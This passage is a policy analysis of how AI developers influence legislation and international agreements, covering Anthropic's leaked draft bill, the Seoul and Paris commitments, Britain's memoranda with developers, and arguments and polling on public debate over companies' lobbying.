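The SAFE AI Act draft would also let the government limit how quickly a developer increases its models' capabilities. Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, but Anthropic's bill included no such limit. Cimino said the ideas were too new to turn into legislation. Three members of Congress had put them into draft legislation by December, though most of their measures would take 18 months to come into force.

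The other developers' positions are less clear, because trade associations often spoke for them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Meta, wants a single national standard. The association was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that large developers supported disclosure and outside audits, but he did not name a company or a clause.

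Anthropic may also have influenced a bill that has not appeared. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a bipartisan safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who thought it was the only one with a chance before 2027. That autumn, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl News report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. The claim came from unnamed sources, and Newsquawk's summary does not explain the disagreements. If the claim is true, one company's objections delayed a bill backed by the Senate majority leader, and voters can't tell whether Anthropic was asking for stronger or weaker rules.

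### What the leak changed

Within two days of publication, Anthropic had promised to rewrite the preemption clause, reconsider the risk thresholds and offer new proposals on evaluators. The preemption promise is the best evidence that publicity mattered, because Cimino made it in direct response to critics and conceded that the wording did not match the framework's intent. Congressional staff might have raised the same problem privately, but Anthropic had been circulating the draft for weeks without announcing any change.

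The company did not give up the central features of its bill. Cimino defended the need for a court order and said only that Anthropic would continue the dialogue about the burden of proof. On 5 November Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft. A promise to revise is worth much less than a revised text, particularly on questions that a few words decide, such as who picks the evaluator.

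Other events better explain the stronger bills that followed the leak. Trahan changed her preemption clause a month after Politico's report, but Democrats had won the House in between, and critics of preemption had been pressing her since June. The summer's incidents had also given every legislator a reason to seek stronger rules. At most, the reaction to Anthropic's draft gave other sponsors an early warning that safety groups would no longer accept the July compromise.

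### Whether private drafts are ordinary practice

Companies and campaign groups often send legislators proposed wording in private, as Meta did over the EU's AI Act and Google and Microsoft did over the code of practice. Legislators also negotiate bills in private. The Institute for Law & AI describes the June draft as the product of months of negotiation between Obernolte and Trahan, who showed it to the public only when they had agreed on a text. Private lobbying can also serve states' interests. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic was urging members of Congress to vote against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

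So Anthropic did nothing unusual by sharing a draft with a few offices, and it had already published the ideas behind most of the text. If a member of Congress had introduced the bill, everyone could have read it before a vote. But they might not have known who wrote it, and the sponsors might already have settled the main compromises. In 2024 Anthropic published its itemised requests on California's SB 1047 while legislators could still act on them. It could have done the same with this bill, perhaps after a first round of comments from the offices that had asked for the draft.

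## Developers at international summits and in agreements with governments

AI developers can influence much of what leads up to an international summit, though they have no vote there. Governments invite chief executives to meet heads of state, ask company researchers to comment on expert reports, and present companies' voluntary pledges as results of the summit. Some governments also sign agreements with individual developers. Legislatures have little role in these processes, and the public usually sees a text only after the parties have agreed on it.

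### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit and announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, such as China's Zhipu. Meta and xAI signed too. The British government later added more companies, according to the update log of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and by February 2025 there were 20.

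It is unclear who drafted the Seoul commitments. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, classes *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* as a proposal by a private company, but its summary of the text describes an announcement on behalf of the British and South Korean governments.

The companies promised to assess their models' risks, to be accountable for managing those risks and to be open about how they did so. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, that set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below these thresholds, it would not develop or release the model.

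That last promise is less strict than it sounds because each company chose its own thresholds. One developer might decide not to release a model that helps a chemistry graduate make a nerve agent, while another might set its limit at a model that helps someone with no training. The second company could then release a model that helps only the graduate, the first would have to withhold it, and both would have kept their promise. The Next Web (2024) also pointed out that nobody could enforce the commitments.

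METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published safety policies in 2025. These included most of the best-known American developers, but the other eight of the 20 signatories had no policy that METR counted. At the 2025 summit in Paris, speakers described the response to voluntary commitments as patchy, MLex reported. One speaker was from Cohere, a Canadian developer that had signed the Seoul text. The speakers also thought the many overlapping pledges complicated developers' work, and experts there suggested that legislation might be needed.

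At Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, four developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. The magazine asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and were a historic first, but did not address the missing access.

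The clearest dispute over the Seoul text concerned Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first safety document about three weeks later. That August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its pledge to be transparent. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments. The complaint was reasonable, but the Seoul text set no deadline for publishing test results on a particular model, so it did not settle whether Google had broken its pledge.

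### Paris and New Delhi

Britain had limited the Bletchley summit to 100 people from 30 countries, mostly ones with advanced AI industries, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. France invited far more people to its February 2025 summit and dropped "safety" from the name. The programme covered work, culture, the environment and access to AI in poorer countries. The summit was also an occasion to attract money. EPC's *The Paris Summit* reports that President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure the day before it opened.

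The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that fifty-eight countries signed the declaration, including China but not the United States or Britain. The Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration* also lists the consumer organisation BEUC and the Center for Democracy and Technology as signatories. Hugging Face was the only AI company to sign in its own name.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had criticised the text before its release, warning that the agenda lacked the safety commitments of earlier summits (UKTN, *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute*, 2025). *Paris summit’s AI pinky promises aren’t enough*, an opinion column in the Deccan Herald, warned against repeating the slow response to car safety, noting that thousands of people died before seatbelts became mandatory in the 1960s.

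India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the global South, with a large public exhibition. The United States and Britain both endorsed its declaration. Developers made new voluntary commitments there to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Both commitments are useful, particularly to countries whose languages most tests leave out, but neither would stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

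Safety promises weakened as the guest list grew, but the politics also changed over the same period. The Trump administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and Vice-President JD Vance used the event to call for pro-growth policies. A smaller meeting in 2025 might not have agreed on anything stricter.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted a smaller meeting, mostly by video. It followed up talks between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian that June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). About 50 people took part, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Governments and companies signed the resulting joint declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

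Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits Sakana AI.

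The French presidency described the declaration as the first to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response to the risks of advanced models. This overstates what was new, since 16 companies had already made detailed commitments in Seoul. Unlike in Seoul, governments endorsed the same text as the companies and made promises of their own.

The promise about outside testing is heavily hedged. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Suppose a developer normally gives outside testers five days with a model, and the testers say they need five weeks. The developer could refuse and still keep its promise, because five days is its existing practice.

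In a stronger passage, all signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent evaluation. How much this adds depends on the country, because the commitment requires nothing where no authority has set or recognised a standard.

In the firmest new promise, developers commit to building mechanisms that can halt any model within their control, including during training and internal use. For models that people can download and modify, they only acknowledge the danger that users will remove the safeguards. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration has no deadlines, no common limits on risk and no penalties.

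The Élysée, Macron's office, published the declaration, but it names no drafter, and the governments' versions differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for quick results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification", as does the Dutch version. Published drafts might have shown who wanted the word in or out, which matters because verification would mean checking whether companies and governments keep their promises.

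### Who stayed out, and what critics said

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, so Macron overstated the result when he wrote on X that everyone had made commitments. Google and Meta had both signed the Seoul text, which suggests they don't object to voluntary pledges in principle. They may have disliked the wording or followed the US government's lead, or they may not have signed yet, since the declaration remained open to new signatories. Companies could sign without attending, since ten signed but executives from only seven took part.

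CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made the same criticism in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. He did not object to the contents but thought they would never work without regulators to follow up, because voluntary standards had failed before. Canada also had reason to be careful because it will be judging the conduct of a company it partly funds. Shortly before the meeting, its government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, which also signed the declaration.

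Supporters included LawZero, the safety organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, and SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, welcomed the presence of business leaders, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. If they do, outsiders could compare models without relying on each company's description of its models' dangers.

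Seven weeks earlier, some of the same governments had signed a declaration without companies. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory pre-release testing by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They also wanted UN members to consider a new international body that could verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed both texts.

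The companies may have caused the softer wording in November, but so may the other governments. France, Japan and Britain joined the Paris Call but had not signed the September call. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. A text that had to satisfy these governments might have dropped mandatory testing even if no companies had been present.

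| | Who agreed | Outside testing | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Companies explain what part outsiders play, if any | Frameworks by February 2025 |
| September 2026 call | 21 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory before release | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies at first | "Where appropriate" | None |

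### Civil society and countries without frontier developers

Countries without a frontier developer have taken part more in the declarations than in the companies' promises. Dozens of them signed the 2025 Paris declaration, but they had no formal part in the Seoul commitments, under which companies answer mainly to the governments that already hosted them or tested their models. Sierra Leone joined the November 2026 meeting. The declaration refers to making evaluation results more accessible across regions, but it does not give Sierra Leone a right to test a model that people there use, or to see a report that a company has given to Britain.

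Civil society groups had a smaller role. Canada's version of the Paris Call names four supporting organisations, including LawZero and SaferAI, but the Dutch version omits them. All four work on AI policy or safety, and none represents consumers or workers, although the consumer group BEUC had signed the Paris declaration the year before. Signing is also a weak form of access, because a group that sees a finished text can only endorse it or stay away, whereas a company whose signature the host badly wants can ask for changes to the wording.

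### Britain's memoranda with three developers

Britain has also made agreements with individual developers. Its technology department published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The memoranda are voluntary statements of intent with no legal force, and any purchase has to go through a separate procurement process.

| Company | Uses of AI | Other cooperation |
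|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Explore using its Claude models in public services | Research with the AI Security Institute; data on how AI affects the economy |
| OpenAI | Explore uses in areas such as justice, defence and education | Possible investment in data centres; sharing technical information with the institute |
| Google DeepMind | Early access to scientific models for British researchers; possible uses in schools | An automated materials laboratory; safety research with the institute |

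The government gains technical information, tools and the prospect of investment, while the companies gain regular contact with the officials who might later buy their products or regulate them. Britain's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) needs the developers' cooperation because no British law requires them to provide a model for testing. That is a good reason for an agreement on testing, but a weaker one for including testing in the same document as sales and investment, since a department that hopes for a data centre may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result.

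Martha Dark of Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and human rights, called the OpenAI memorandum hopelessly vague and warned that the government's data would be very valuable to the company. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, argued that Britain could not get the benefits of AI without companies like OpenAI, but this did not address Dark's objections. A better reply is that the memorandum is non-binding, so it can't entitle OpenAI to any data, although it may make a later data agreement more likely.

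Parliament did not have to approve any of the three memoranda. The government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, which gives members a chance to object, but a memorandum with a company is not a treaty. Members can send ministers written questions, and the Commons science and technology committee can call ministers and executives to give evidence. Anyone can file a freedom of information request, though the department may withhold commercially sensitive material. These checks all happen after a memorandum is signed. Publishing a draft, or reporting to the committee each year on what each side had delivered, would place little burden on the government.

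### Whether pledges delay laws or prepare them

Britain offers the best evidence that agreements with developers delay legislation. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 the government had signed memoranda with three of those companies but had not introduced a bill. The memoranda may not have caused the delay, since ministers' desire for investment or their wariness of a dispute with Washington could also have held up a bill.

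California offers the best evidence that voluntary commitments prepare the way for legislation. SB 53's main duty, to publish a safety framework and follow it, is close to what the Seoul signatories had promised. New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice contain similar duties. Legislators could require a framework more easily once a dozen companies had written one, because no company could plausibly claim that it was impossible.

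But signing a pledge did not commit companies to supporting a law. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, three months after Seoul, Scott Wiener replied that his bill would have large labs do what they had already committed to doing. Google and Meta, which had also signed in Seoul, opposed it too. Their objections to liability and state regulation were consistent with the pledge, which covered neither, but legislators could not rely on the pledge as a sign of support for binding rules.

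The pledge may also have limited the law that followed. SB 53 leaves each developer to choose its own risk thresholds, as the Seoul commitments did. But the working group that Newsom appointed after his veto had favoured transparency for its own reasons, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the pledge limited the law.

Companies can also pledge less than the law will require of them. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, Illinois had already enacted a law requiring annual audits of large developers. From 2028, that law will give outsiders a firmer role than the two companies promised in Paris, although an audit of a company does not necessarily test its models.

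## Arguments for and against open debate over developers' positions

People who call for open debate about developers' policy positions may want any of three things. Developers could publish what they ask of officials. Critics, rival companies and legislators could argue about those requests in public before anyone acts on them. Governments could restrict the advocacy itself, for instance by capping election spending or banning some private meetings.

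Suppose a developer wants Congress to exempt from safety testing any models it uses only internally. If the law required publication, the developer could still send its proposed wording privately to a committee but would have to post a copy. A public debate would need more, such as a hearing where an outside expert described how an internal model could cause harm and the developer answered. A restriction might stop the developer from sending the wording at all.

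Most arguments support one of these measures without supporting the others. Citizens' interest in knowing who wrote a clause is a reason for publication, but not for silencing the author. The worry that rich companies drown out everyone else is a reason to limit spending. It is even a reason not to rely on public debate, which those companies can also use their money to dominate.

### The case for openness

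The case rests on four premises:

- People who must live under a rule are entitled to examine the reasons for it.
- Developers have a financial stake in the rules and hold information that others lack.
- Criticism exposes mistakes that the authors of a proposal miss.
- People can accept and correct a decision more easily if officials made it in the open.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas defended the entitlement to reasons in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), arguing that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. The test is hypothetical, but people can't tell whether they could accept a clause if they don't know the reason for it. When California's legislators dropped outside audits from SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", supporters of the audits had no argument they could respond to. Habermas's test applies to laws, so the duty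 to explain falls mainly on legislators, but it extends to a developer's requests when legislators rely on them.

Developers have a financial stake in AI policy and exclusive knowledge that makes their claims hard for officials to check. Each of these matters more because of the other. When a developer publishes a position, outsiders therefore also need the cost estimates or test results it used to support that position.

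John Stuart Mill made the classic argument from error in *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Mill thought people should hear objections from someone who believes them, because a teacher's summary would not do them justice. By that reasoning, neither a developer's policy staff nor a congressional aide can stand in for the critics. Anthropic circulated its bill privately for weeks, but promised to rewrite the preemption clause only after a leak let critics read the bill.

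Mill, however, wanted experts rather than the public to write laws. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he proposed that a small expert commission draft bills and that Parliament debate them and accept or reject them. His view is compatible with leaving technical drafting to specialists, as long as others can criticize the draft before it becomes binding.

The premise about acceptance is the weakest of the four, because people who see how officials bargained might trust a rule less. The premise about correction is stronger. If a state drops an audit requirement because there are too few auditors, it can restore the requirement once there are enough, but only if someone recorded the reason.

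### Whether developers are ordinary companies

Chalfant (2026) published three views in *Debatable* on how much the industry should influence AI law. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, argued that American corporations exist to enrich their shareholders, so nobody should believe them when they claim to be public-minded. He wanted AI companies to be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author".

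Cost is another argument for treating developers like any other business. Training frontier models is so expensive that only companies that satisfy investors and suppliers of computing power can keep doing it. Even a developer that began with other aims must therefore pursue profit, and it is unlikely to keep paying a policy team whose proposals seriously reduce that profit. On this view, officials should read a developer's proposals as they would an oil company's.

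The opposing view is that developers differ in ways that matter for policy. Anthropic supported SB 53 and lobbied against a moratorium on state AI laws, while OpenAI, Google and Meta asked for preemption. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* contrasts OpenAI's ideas on tax reform and a four-day week with Anthropic's on transparency, export controls and government evaluation of models. These disagreements let legislators check one developer's claims against another's.

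But developers that support different policies may still have the same motive. A company that sells to cautious businesses can profit from a reputation for safety, and chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Axios also points out that executives can propose sweeping policies that they know will probably not be enacted, and later claim to have warned Washington.

It makes sense to assume that developers seek profit when deciding what they should disclose, because outsiders can't measure sincerity and the same rules should apply to every company. But that assumption is a poor basis for judging a particular proposal, since a self-interested company can still be right about whether a test works.

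### Candour and secrecy

Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Chalfant that regulators who ignore what companies know about new capabilities and how reliable tests are could write rules that fail or cause harm. Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliate of the industry-funded network Leading the Future, called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI without working closely with its builders.

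These are good arguments for consulting developers, and Hauser agreed that government should collect as much information from them as possible. But a developer can usually give the same advice in a public letter, so these arguments don't justify secrecy.

A better argument for privacy is that people may speak more honestly and change their minds more easily without an audience. The political theorist Jon Elster compared the closed convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787 with the French assembly that began debating its own constitution in public two years later. He judged the American discussions much better and the French ones more prone to demagoguery. But the Americans then published their draft, and state conventions argued over it for months before it took effect. The comparison supports discussing a text privately at first, then publishing it while it can still change.

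Some technical advice should stay secret for longer. If a developer finds that a particular sequence of questions gets its model to explain how to make a virus more contagious, it needs to share the sequence with regulators but not with the public. It can still publish the rule it wants and describe the danger in general terms.

### Whether public argument makes AI partisan

Public disputes could make technical questions partisan. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines four episodes of AI regulation in US states between 2019 and 2022. In Colorado in 2021, ten insurance associations and several other business witnesses opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing or sought radical changes to it. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported the bill. No academics testified, and legislators voted along party lines.

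The following year Colorado restricted facial recognition. Six academics supported the bill, only two witnesses opposed it, and Republicans split. Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature voted unanimously to let the public inspect the software used in pretrial release decisions. To win that vote, the sponsor had dropped a requirement to show that the software was free from bias.

These episodes do not show that openness causes polarisation, because legislators held public hearings on the bipartisan bills too. The choice of witnesses and how they described the problem seem to have mattered more. Jacobson and colleagues looked only at bills that passed, so they would have missed any that partisanship blocked.

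They also surveyed 129 state legislators, about 2 percent of those they invited, with none from California or Texas. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups worth listening to on AI. On specific ethical and security questions, the two parties gave academics about the same rank. A hearing that includes independent researchers may therefore be less likely to split legislators than one with only companies and campaigners.

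Democratic and Republican voters still agree about much of AI safety, but they differ on international coordination. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May and found that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently.

### Money, exposure and the right to speak

Money is a more serious problem for public debate. The two AI election networks, Leading the Future and Public First, mostly paid for advertisements that never mentioned AI, which is not the exchange of reasons that Mill or Habermas defended. But companies have an even greater advantage in private, where critics may not know that there is an argument to answer. The imbalance is therefore a reason to limit spending or to pay for poorer groups to take part, not a reason for secrecy.

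Open debate may also hurt developers that propose rules more than those that stay silent. Anthropic drew heavy criticism for its leaked bill, while companies that left their objections to trade associations drew little. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 43 percent of 1,690 US adults said that the rules AI companies propose are designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9 percent said mainly to protect the public, 15 percent said both equally, and 33 percent were unsure. However, the survey described the benefit to companies only as favouring "established players" and blocking competition, so respondents who suspected companies of wanting weak rules had no option that fitted.

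The objection that the most open company takes the most criticism is a good one if publication is voluntary. It is much weaker if every developer must publish its requests, including those it makes through associations. A published record can also protect a company when opponents of regulation make self-serving accusations of regulatory capture, as they sometimes do, because the company can point to what it asked for.

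In the United States, the rights to speak and to petition the government protect companies as well as individuals. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954) the Supreme Court upheld a law that made lobbyists register and report. In *Citizens United* (2010) it struck down a ban on independent election spending by corporations but upheld disclosure rules. American law therefore leaves much more room to require disclosure of companies' political activity than to restrict it.

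Compulsory disclosure also has limits. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists, because members could face reprisals. Small advocacy groups might need similar protection today, since OpenAI has subpoenaed its critics. A large developer would struggle to claim that it faced the same danger from publishing a letter to a Senate committee.

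### Whether there is time

AI may change faster than people can deliberate about it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that government regulation and standard-setting are unlikely to adapt quickly enough. It proposes that private bodies, overseen by government, certify developers that opt in. In return, the developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This might speed up technical decisions, but legislators would still have to decide how strict the certifiers should be and how much protection to give, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby them on both.

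Debate can also be fairly quick. The drafters of the European code of practice collected hundreds of comments on their first draft in two weeks. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* describes a more structured exercise from 2023, in which organisers asked Americans how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and vaccines.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reports that each topic took about two weeks, involved at least 1,500 people and cost around $10,000. Participants wrote responses and voted on one another's, and the organisers also consulted experts. About 90 percent of recruits completed each dialogue. The exercise shows that consulting a broad sample of the public can be quick and cheap. But participants were writing guidelines for chatbots, so it doesn't show whether they could judge a bill's enforcement clause.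 In an emergency, officials might also have to act first and publish the companies' advice afterwards.

### What the public wants, and how well polls measure it

Openness would achieve less if the public had nothing to contribute. Polls show some of what people want, but they can't settle whether the public has something to contribute. Useful American surveys include YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026), AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and a Pew Research Center study by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) in *Americans and AI 2026*. Anthropic (2026) also published a survey using YouGov's panel.

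| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 1,116 US adults, March 2026 | How much more or less regulated should the AI industry be? | 59% much more, 20% somewhat more |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Government-led or company-led safety standards? | 62% government, 24% companies |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes? | 49% government, 15% companies, 35% unsure |
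| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | How confident are you that government can regulate AI effectively? | 67% have little or no confidence |
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over, late 2025 | Whom do you trust to decide how AI is developed and used? | 43% independent experts, 20% federal government, 15% AI companies |

YouGov showed each respondent 25 of 45 industries, so only about 620 people would have answered the question about AI.

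Americans want regulation but have little confidence in the institutions that would write it. About six in ten also told Gottfried and colleagues that they weren't confident that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Whether people trust companies or the government less depends on the question. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*, respondents trusted AI companies more than the federal government to *use* AI responsibly. Someone might reasonably trust a company to operate its own product but not to set the rules for it.

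Interested parties run some of these polls. One, the AI Policy Institute, is an advocacy group that recruited its respondents from opt-in online panels. It claims in a heading that more than 65 percent of Republicans supported each oversight measure it tested, but elsewhere in the same report it gives 61 percent for government-led standards.

Its result on preemption is also easy to misread. Only 16 percent of voters would bar states from regulating AI, and half would let states regulate it until Congress passes a federal law. The institute emphasises that 70 percent want states to keep some authority, a figure that includes this half. But these voters might well accept a federal law that replaced state rules, which is roughly what several developers want.

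Polls can also prompt people to give opinions they barely hold. Verasight found that 89 percent of respondents supported making companies disclose safety tests of their most powerful systems, but the published results for that question include no "unsure" answers. When the same respondents were asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56 percent said they didn't know enough about the situation. A developer that cites "the public" in support of its bill may be relying on broad sympathy, which is weak evidence of support for any particular clause.

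Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a more demanding method. In December 2025 they had 14,239 people in seven countries choose between pairs of invented policies. The policies varied at random in whether the goal was safety or innovation, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

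Participants chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Their preferences for government control and for international rules were about a quarter as large. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government control, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The policies concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so the results apply only indirectly to rules for training frontier models.

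They found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs gave safety less priority than others did. This supports the case for wider debate, because most officials and company executives belong to that group. If they settle the rules among themselves, they may give safety less weight than the public would, even if everyone acts in good faith.

### How framing moves legislators and voters

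Public debate also gives interested parties more chances to persuade. Schiff and Schiff tested this in late 2021 by working with an AI think tank to send one of several emails to each of more than 7,300 US state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Some emails told a story, such as a man's wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank.

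Stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the control group and expert information raised it by 28 percent. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices in the control group had responded, about 134 would have responded to a story and 128 to expert information. Ethical and economic messages worked equally well.

Schiff and Schiff (2024) explain in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, not supporting a bill. A story can attract attention and still fail to persuade. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies.

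Private briefings may also affect people who don't attend them. The political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed about 75 legislators in a southern state on real bills and compared their positions with those of colleagues he had not briefed. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he discussed how lawmakers take cues from better-informed colleagues. The bills weren't about AI, but a developer that briefs a few well-placed offices could reach many more legislators through such cues.

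Ordinary people respond to framing too. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation.

The alternatives people are offered can matter as much as the message. The AI Policy Institute found that 57 percent of voters preferred a ban on local data centres to data centres with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was data centres with safety rules, support for the same ban fell to 38 percent. Whoever decides which options reach the public therefore has considerable power over the answer. But the argument that rules could lose America its lead in AI is less effective than its users hope. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026)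 reports that most of the 1,741 registered voters it polled chose rules even at that risk.

Public concern doesn't always reach legislators either. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public tweets on AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress. Rises in public attention tended to come before rises in Congress's attention, but only when people discussed AI in general or its economic effects, not its ethics. Twitter users aren't representative of the public, the data predate ChatGPT, and a change that comes first isn't necessarily the cause. Still, the study gives little reason to assume that legislators will respond to ethical objections just because they are public.

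None of these experiments tested a message from a frontier developer or compared reactions to the same message with and without the company's name. They do show that framing can change people's opinions, which is a reason to let opponents reply and to tell audiences who is speaking.

### What developers should publish, and what they should not

The case for publication holds up best against the objections. Secrecy does little to reduce the influence of money, and the need for technical advice justifies withholding only some kinds of information.

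| Information | When to publish it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed bill text, amendments and formal requests to officials | While officials can still change the rule | Critics can find errors only if they can read the wording |
| Cost estimates and test results behind a request | With the request, minus dangerous details | Outsiders cannot check the argument without them |
| Funding of coalitions and advertisements | Before people decide whether to believe them | The speaker's interest affects how much weight a claim deserves |
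| Early technical conversations with officials | The fact of the meeting promptly; the content once there is a draft | People need room to change their minds |
| Unreleased products and trade secrets | After release, if at all | Rivals could profit from them |
| Security flaws and instructions for causing harm | Never in usable form | Criminals could use them |

Public debate is most useful when a technical question contains a choice about values. Engineers are the right people to say whether a test can detect a model's ability to design a virus. But whether a government should be able to stop a model that threatens 40 lives, or only one that threatens more than 50, depends partly on values. Developers may have useful opinions about that, but so may doctors, insurers and the people who would be at risk.

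Restricting developers' advocacy needs a separate and stronger justification than making it public, because a ban would stop developers from making their case and could deprive officials of advice they need. Limits on spending or gifts would restrict the exchange of information less than limits on what a company may tell a regulator, but US courts would allow few limits on independent election spending.

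## Ways for outsiders to review developers' policy work

A developer can e-mail a draft AI bill to congressional offices and ask them to keep it private. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, and the public read its draft only because it leaked. Without a leak, what outsiders learn depends on disclosure laws, the independence of officials, and the few groups that track AI companies' political activity.

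The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, set a useful benchmark for disclosure in its *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024). It asks governments to publish who is lobbying and for whom, which officials the lobbyists contact, which rule they want to influence and what they want from it. It also asks governments to publish the documents that lobbyists hand over, with exceptions such as market-sensitive information. By this standard, anyone should be able to read the draft bill, but the recommendation isn't binding.

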